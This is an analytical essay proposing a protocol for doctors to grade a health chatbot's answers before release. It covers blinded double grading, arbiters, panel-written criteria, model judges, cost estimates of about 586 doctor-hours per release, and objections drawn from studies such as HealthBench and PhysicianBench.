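OpenAI has disclosed more about its doctors' verdicts than many studies of approved eye products have about theirs. Outside researchers could count how many doctors graded each HealthBench case and how often those doctors disagreed. The researchers could also see what the grading lacked, such as second readings by the same doctor. In June 2026, OpenAI said that a new model did well on the company's own health evaluations. To judge claims like this, readers need the same details about the evaluations behind them.

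Google's researchers have used stronger procedures for eye software, including the random check of agreed grades in Thailand, so a large AI company can run them, at least for photographs.

In *MedRealMM*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe how rubrics are built at JD Health, a Chinese company whose online hospital handled more than 180 million consultations in 2024. They took 5,620 points in real consultations at which a doctor had to interpret a patient's picture or test report. For each one, a language model drafted a rubric from the conversation and the doctor's reply. Physicians then listed missing criteria and wrong weights, and another model revised the rubric. This was repeated until the physicians had no more changes.

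This takes less work than writing every rubric by hand, but the stopping rule shows only that one group of physicians was satisfied. A second group might have wanted different criteria. Another problem is that the original doctors' replies helped to shape the rubrics, which gave those doctors an advantage over the models. The leading models scored below the doctors, mainly because they lost more points for errors. The physicians removed criteria that were too specific to the doctors' replies, which should have reduced the advantage but may not have eliminated it.

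In *PhysicianBench*, by Stanford researchers Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026), physicians wrote 100 tasks for AI systems that work in patients' electronic records, and a separate panel of 11 physicians reviewed every task in several rounds. The panel's checklist included whether the instructions were clear and the clinical reasoning was correct. A reviewer who didn't write a criterion is more likely than its writer to notice that it can be read two ways.

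Developers can't rely on public benchmarks to replace their own labelling. *InclusionMed* examined 388 benchmarks and kept four, none of which mainly tests answers to patients and the public. On HealthBench Professional, the ten highest-ranked models all scored better on communicating with patients than on clinical decisions. Graders will therefore see many answers that are written better than they are reasoned medically, which is a reason to label communication and clinical judgement separately.

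### A protocol for 2,000 answers

When doctors label a new version of a health chatbot's answers before release, the answers should come from the finished product, with the instructions, search tools and filters that users will get. FDA favours the same approach for devices, according to Hall Render, because tests of the underlying model alone can miss the effects of those additions. The sample should also include long conversations, because a chatbot that starts with general information may end by telling someone what to do.

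Most of the sample should be questions chosen at random from those people really ask, so that the developer can estimate how often the chatbot gives dangerous advice. The rest should be emergencies and other high-risk questions, which would otherwise be too rare to study. The emergencies have to be different from one another, unlike those in the test of ChatGPT Health, which used many versions of a few.

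The developer should collect several replies to each high-risk question, because one safe reply about chest pain doesn't show that the next person who asks will get one. The best model that Liu and colleagues tested completed 46% of tasks on a single attempt, but only 28% on all three of three attempts. Their tasks took an average of 27 operations in a patient's record, so short answers probably vary less.

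**A panel writes the criteria for high-risk topics.** Such topics might include chest pain, fever in small children, drug interactions, pregnancy and suicidal thoughts. The panel has nine doctors from several specialties and uses the RAND/UCLA method. Patients help decide how much risk is acceptable. When three separate panels of this kind judged which heart procedures were necessary, any two agreed on at least 92% of scenarios.

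The criteria should penalise answers that recommend too much care as well as those that recommend too little. A chatbot that sent everyone with indigestion to hospital would never miss a heart attack, but it would send people for care they don't need, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and FDA agree is also a harm. FDA also suggests that a specific instruction may still be an instruction even with "talk to your doctor" added. A grader therefore shouldn't pass an answer that recommends a toxic dose of vitamin D just because it ends with that advice.

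The panel should also help set the pass mark before anyone has seen a label. One way to meet Lenz's objection is to base the mark on the old chatbot's performance. The developer could require that the new chatbot make severe errors no more often than the old one on the same questions, with the same graders, and add a fixed ceiling for emergencies. This comparison is less sensitive to graders' false alarms than a fixed limit, though the ceiling would still need a correction for them.

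**Doctors add missing context to some of the questions.** In HealthBench, they disagreed on 28% of cases in which the question was ambiguous or lacked information, and on 13% of cases with no uncertainty. It is better to keep 1,700 questions as people typed them and write fuller versions of 300 others, adding details such as age, country and how long the symptoms have lasted. Filling in every gap would make the labels more consistent, but the questions would no longer resemble the ones people ask.

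The two kinds of question test different skills. If a daughter asks about her mother's dizziness without giving an age, graders judge whether the chatbot asked how old she is or gave advice that is safe for a frail woman of 82. If the question says that the mother is 82 and has fallen, graders judge the medical advice itself. A chatbot that does well only on the fuller version needs to get better at asking for missing details.

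**Two doctors should label every answer without seeing each other's labels.** In breast screening, readers who could see that a colleague had recalled a woman for more tests were more likely to recall her too. The doctors should have only the information the chatbot had when it replied, and they shouldn't know which version wrote the answer or whether anyone was harmed.

For each answer, the doctors record whether it meets the written criteria, what it leaves out, and how much harm acting on it could cause. They also have a space for any danger the criteria don't cover, which is essential because rubrics often miss a wrong dose that nobody foresaw.

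*Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) describes experts as doing two jobs, setting the reference standard and evaluating the output. It is better to give these jobs to different people, because a panel member who also grades answers knows what the panel meant by "urgent" and may never notice that the written criterion doesn't define the term.

**An arbiter decides the answers the first two doctors disagree on and also reviews some they agree on.** The arbiter gets the same material as the two doctors, without their labels, and doesn't know which answers are in dispute. At HealthBench's rate of disagreement, 450 of the 2,000 answers would need an arbiter. The developer mixes these with 300 answers that both doctors passed. A similar check in Thailand cut the measured sensitivity of Google's eye algorithm from 97% to 86%.

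If those 300 answers contain no dangerous advice, the rate of dangerous advice among all answers that both doctors passed is probably below 1%. If the arbiter flags some, most of the flags may be false alarms, because dangerous answers are rare. Two more doctors therefore need to read the flagged answers before the developer concludes anything from them.

**A second team regrades a sample.** Three other doctors, recruited separately, grade 300 of the answers by the same procedure, and the developer compares the two teams' final labels. Radiologists who discussed X-rays mostly came to agree within their own panel, but for some findings the discussion brought them no closer to a second panel. If the two teams differ much more on one criterion than on the rest, the panel rewrites that criterion and graders apply the new wording to the answers it affects.

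**The dataset should keep all three verdicts, even after the arbiter's vote produces a majority.** A disagreement can be informative even after it is resolved. In Norway, women flagged by one radiologist but then cleared in a consensus discussion were more than twice as likely to develop breast cancer before the next screening as women cleared by both radiologists.

Keeping the verdicts also changes what the developer can honestly publish. Suppose the doctors behave as in HealthBench, so that both pass 1,315 answers, both fail 235 and split on 450, and that the arbiter passes 270 of the splits:

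| How contested answers count | Answers passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 1,315 | 66% |
| By the arbiter's vote | 1,585 | 79% |
| As passes | 1,765 | 88% |

A press release would probably give only the 79%. Readers can see from the other two figures that competent doctors differ on more than a fifth of the answers.

The score is based on the majority labels, which give a better estimate of how often the chatbot's answers are dangerous. But engineers looking for faults to fix should read every answer that either of the first two doctors flagged.

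**A model judge can extend the doctors' labelling, but only to criteria on which it has passed a test.** Once doctors have labelled 2,000 answers, a judge could mark another 50,000 against the same written criteria. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells this kind of system, argues for a similar approach, in which doctors label 1,000 reports instead of 10,000 and a model trained on their labels does the rest. This is reasonable where the criteria spell out what to look for, but it fails where they don't, as the planted mistakes in HealthBench answers showed.

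A judge can agree with the doctors overall and still miss dangerous answers, so the developer should limit how often it may miss each kind of serious mistake. For the developer to be 95% confident that the judge misses fewer than 5% of wrong doses, for example, the judge would have to catch all of about 60 examples. If 2% of the 2,000 answers are dangerous, the sample has only 40 dangerous answers in total. The developer therefore has to plant wrong doses in sound answers and have a doctor confirm that each is a real mistake.

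Some checks need no language model. Liu and colleagues used ordinary code to verify that an AI system had ordered the right drug at the right dose and frequency. A developer could similarly use code to check whether an answer contains the emergency number for the user's country. When a language model judges the answers, it should come from a different company than the chatbot, and the developer has to repeat the test of the judge whenever its maker updates it.

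### What the protocol costs and what it rests on

The main assumption is that a doctor needs six minutes to read and label an answer. At that rate, two doctors spend a total of 400 hours labelling 2,000 answers, and an arbiter spends 45 hours on the 450 they disagree about. Having three doctors label every answer would take 600 hours, and the extra 155 hours would be spent on answers where the first two already agreed.

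The other assumptions are that writing a fuller version of a question takes five minutes, that confirming a planted mistake takes three, and that there are 60 examples of each of five kinds of mistake. In the table, "direct" means the evidence comes from grading AI answers, and "analogy" means it comes from other medical work.

| Step | Doctors' hours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fuller versions of 300 questions | 25 | Direct, but only a correlation |
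| Two blinded graders | 400 | Direct for needing a second doctor; analogy for blinding |
| Arbiter for 450 splits | 45 | Analogy with breast screening |
| Check of 300 agreed answers | 34 | Analogy with retinal photographs |
| Second team on 300 answers | 67 | Analogy with X-rays and hospital records |
| Keeping contested labels | 0 | Direct for how common they are; analogy for the link to harm |
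| Planted mistakes for the model judge | 15 | Direct |
| **Total for each release** | **586** | |

The whole protocol takes slightly less time than having three doctors grade everything. At $150 an hour, it would cost about $88,000 per release.

The panel is a separate expense because its criteria can be reused for many releases. Covering five topics with 400 ratings each would take nine doctors about 350 hours in total, or $52,500, if each doctor rates everything twice at 175 ratings an hour and the panel meets for two days. This estimate excludes time to review the research. The case for the panel is mainly an analogy with studies of surgery. The Japanese and Chinese chatbot projects found higher agreement on tailored criteria, but that is only weak support.

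All these figures scale with the six minutes. Long conversations might take ten minutes, which would raise the total for each release to roughly 950 hours. If doctors disagreed on 35% of answers instead of 22.5%, the arbiter's time would rise from 45 hours to 70.

The developer can test the steps that rest on analogy as it uses them, and cut back those that prove unnecessary. If the arbiter finds almost nothing wrong with the agreed answers in two successive releases, the developer can check fewer of them. If the second team's labels keep matching the first team's, the developer can repeat the second team's labelling only once a year.

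### Objections

A company may change its chatbot every few weeks, and last month's labels then describe answers that the new version no longer gives. This is the most practical complaint about labelling before release, but 20 doctors who each grade for four hours a day could finish 586 hours of work in about eight working days. For a small update, the developer could put 300 high-risk answers through the two graders and the arbiter, which takes 67 hours, and run the full protocol only if the results get worse or the underlying model changes. The FDA is considering a similar approach for devices, in which a company repeats its original tests after a change and compares the results.

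Deciding which updates are small is hard. A company that builds on another firm's model may not know when that model has changed. Hall Render advises such companies to negotiate for notice of updates in their contracts. Running the same few hundred questions every night and comparing the answers would also give some warning of changes.

Others worry that labelling will take scarce doctors away from patients. The protocol takes about 15 weeks of one doctor's working time per release. That is little for a product that more than 200 million people a week might ask about their health, but it could be a lot for a small company with one app. Most of the grading probably doesn't need specialists, since HealthBench doctors gave similar verdicts inside and outside their own fields, although that was a weak test. The panel's criteria would be the easiest part for companies to share. Several companies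 could pay for one set of rules on chest pain without revealing how their products work.

The charge that developers choose their own graders is harder to answer. A company can follow every step and still recruit doctors who like its product, or stop inviting the strict ones. The external reviewers of haemorrhages in childbirth, for example, were much harsher than the internal ones. Companies also have reasons to avoid outside scrutiny. In 62% of the eye-software studies that Ong and colleagues reviewed, the manufacturer had funded the work or its staff were among the authors. Several manufacturers had also declined to join independent comparisons of rival products, or had withdrawn from them.

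The best remedy is for an outside body to pick the graders at random from a list of qualified doctors and keep the questions secret until the test. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA is asking whether independent organisations could maintain test data and supply expert adjudicators. The developer would probably still pay, as drug companies pay for endpoint committees, but it wouldn't know who the graders were or be able to replace them. Until such a body exists, publishing every individual label would at least let outsiders look for unusually lenient graders.

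Some critics will say that doctors are the wrong judges because patients have different priorities. A doctor may fail an answer for not sending someone to a clinic, while the patient knows that the clinic is two hours away and that going would cost them a day's pay. Patients on the panel can influence how much risk the criteria allow, but a few people can't represent everyone who uses a chatbot. Labels also can't show whether people understand an answer. In the Oxford trial, people who consulted chatbots did far worse than the chatbots did alone. The protocol doesn't fix this, so a developer also needs to watch ordinary people use the product. The trained actors FDA mentions would be only a partial substitute because they know what is supposed to be wrong with them.

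The last objection is that delay also harms patients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that badly designed rules could keep useful tools from them. If a new version gives dangerous advice less often than the old one, people keep using the worse chatbot until testing ends.

Whether to delay a release for labelling depends on how likely the new version is to be worse and how long the fault would go unnoticed. Suppose labelling takes two weeks, and a worse version would otherwise stay in use unnoticed for 20 weeks. Suppose also that the improvement and the deterioration would be equally large, and that labelling would reliably tell them apart. Labelling before release then does more good than harm whenever the chance of a worse version is above one in eleven. A fault that users would report within days needs much less testing beforehand, but users wouldn't know to report a missing warning.

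FDA is asking whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted. Lenz notes that the agency has offered a similar trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice. With chatbots, the company seldom learns what happened to the patient, which weakens monitoring. Doctors still have to judge the answers, so monitoring mostly delays their work until after people have acted on the advice.

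A developer can avoid much of the delay by running the new version in the background. The new version answers real questions from users who have agreed to this, but they see only the old version's answers. Doctors label both sets of answers. This "shadow" testing exposes no users to the new version's mistakes, and it can start while engineers are still finishing other parts of the product. It can't show how a conversation with the new version would have continued, because the user is responding to the old one. To test that, the developer could release the new version to a small share of users once it has passed the shadow test, and have doctors label a sample of those conversations before releasing it to everyone else.
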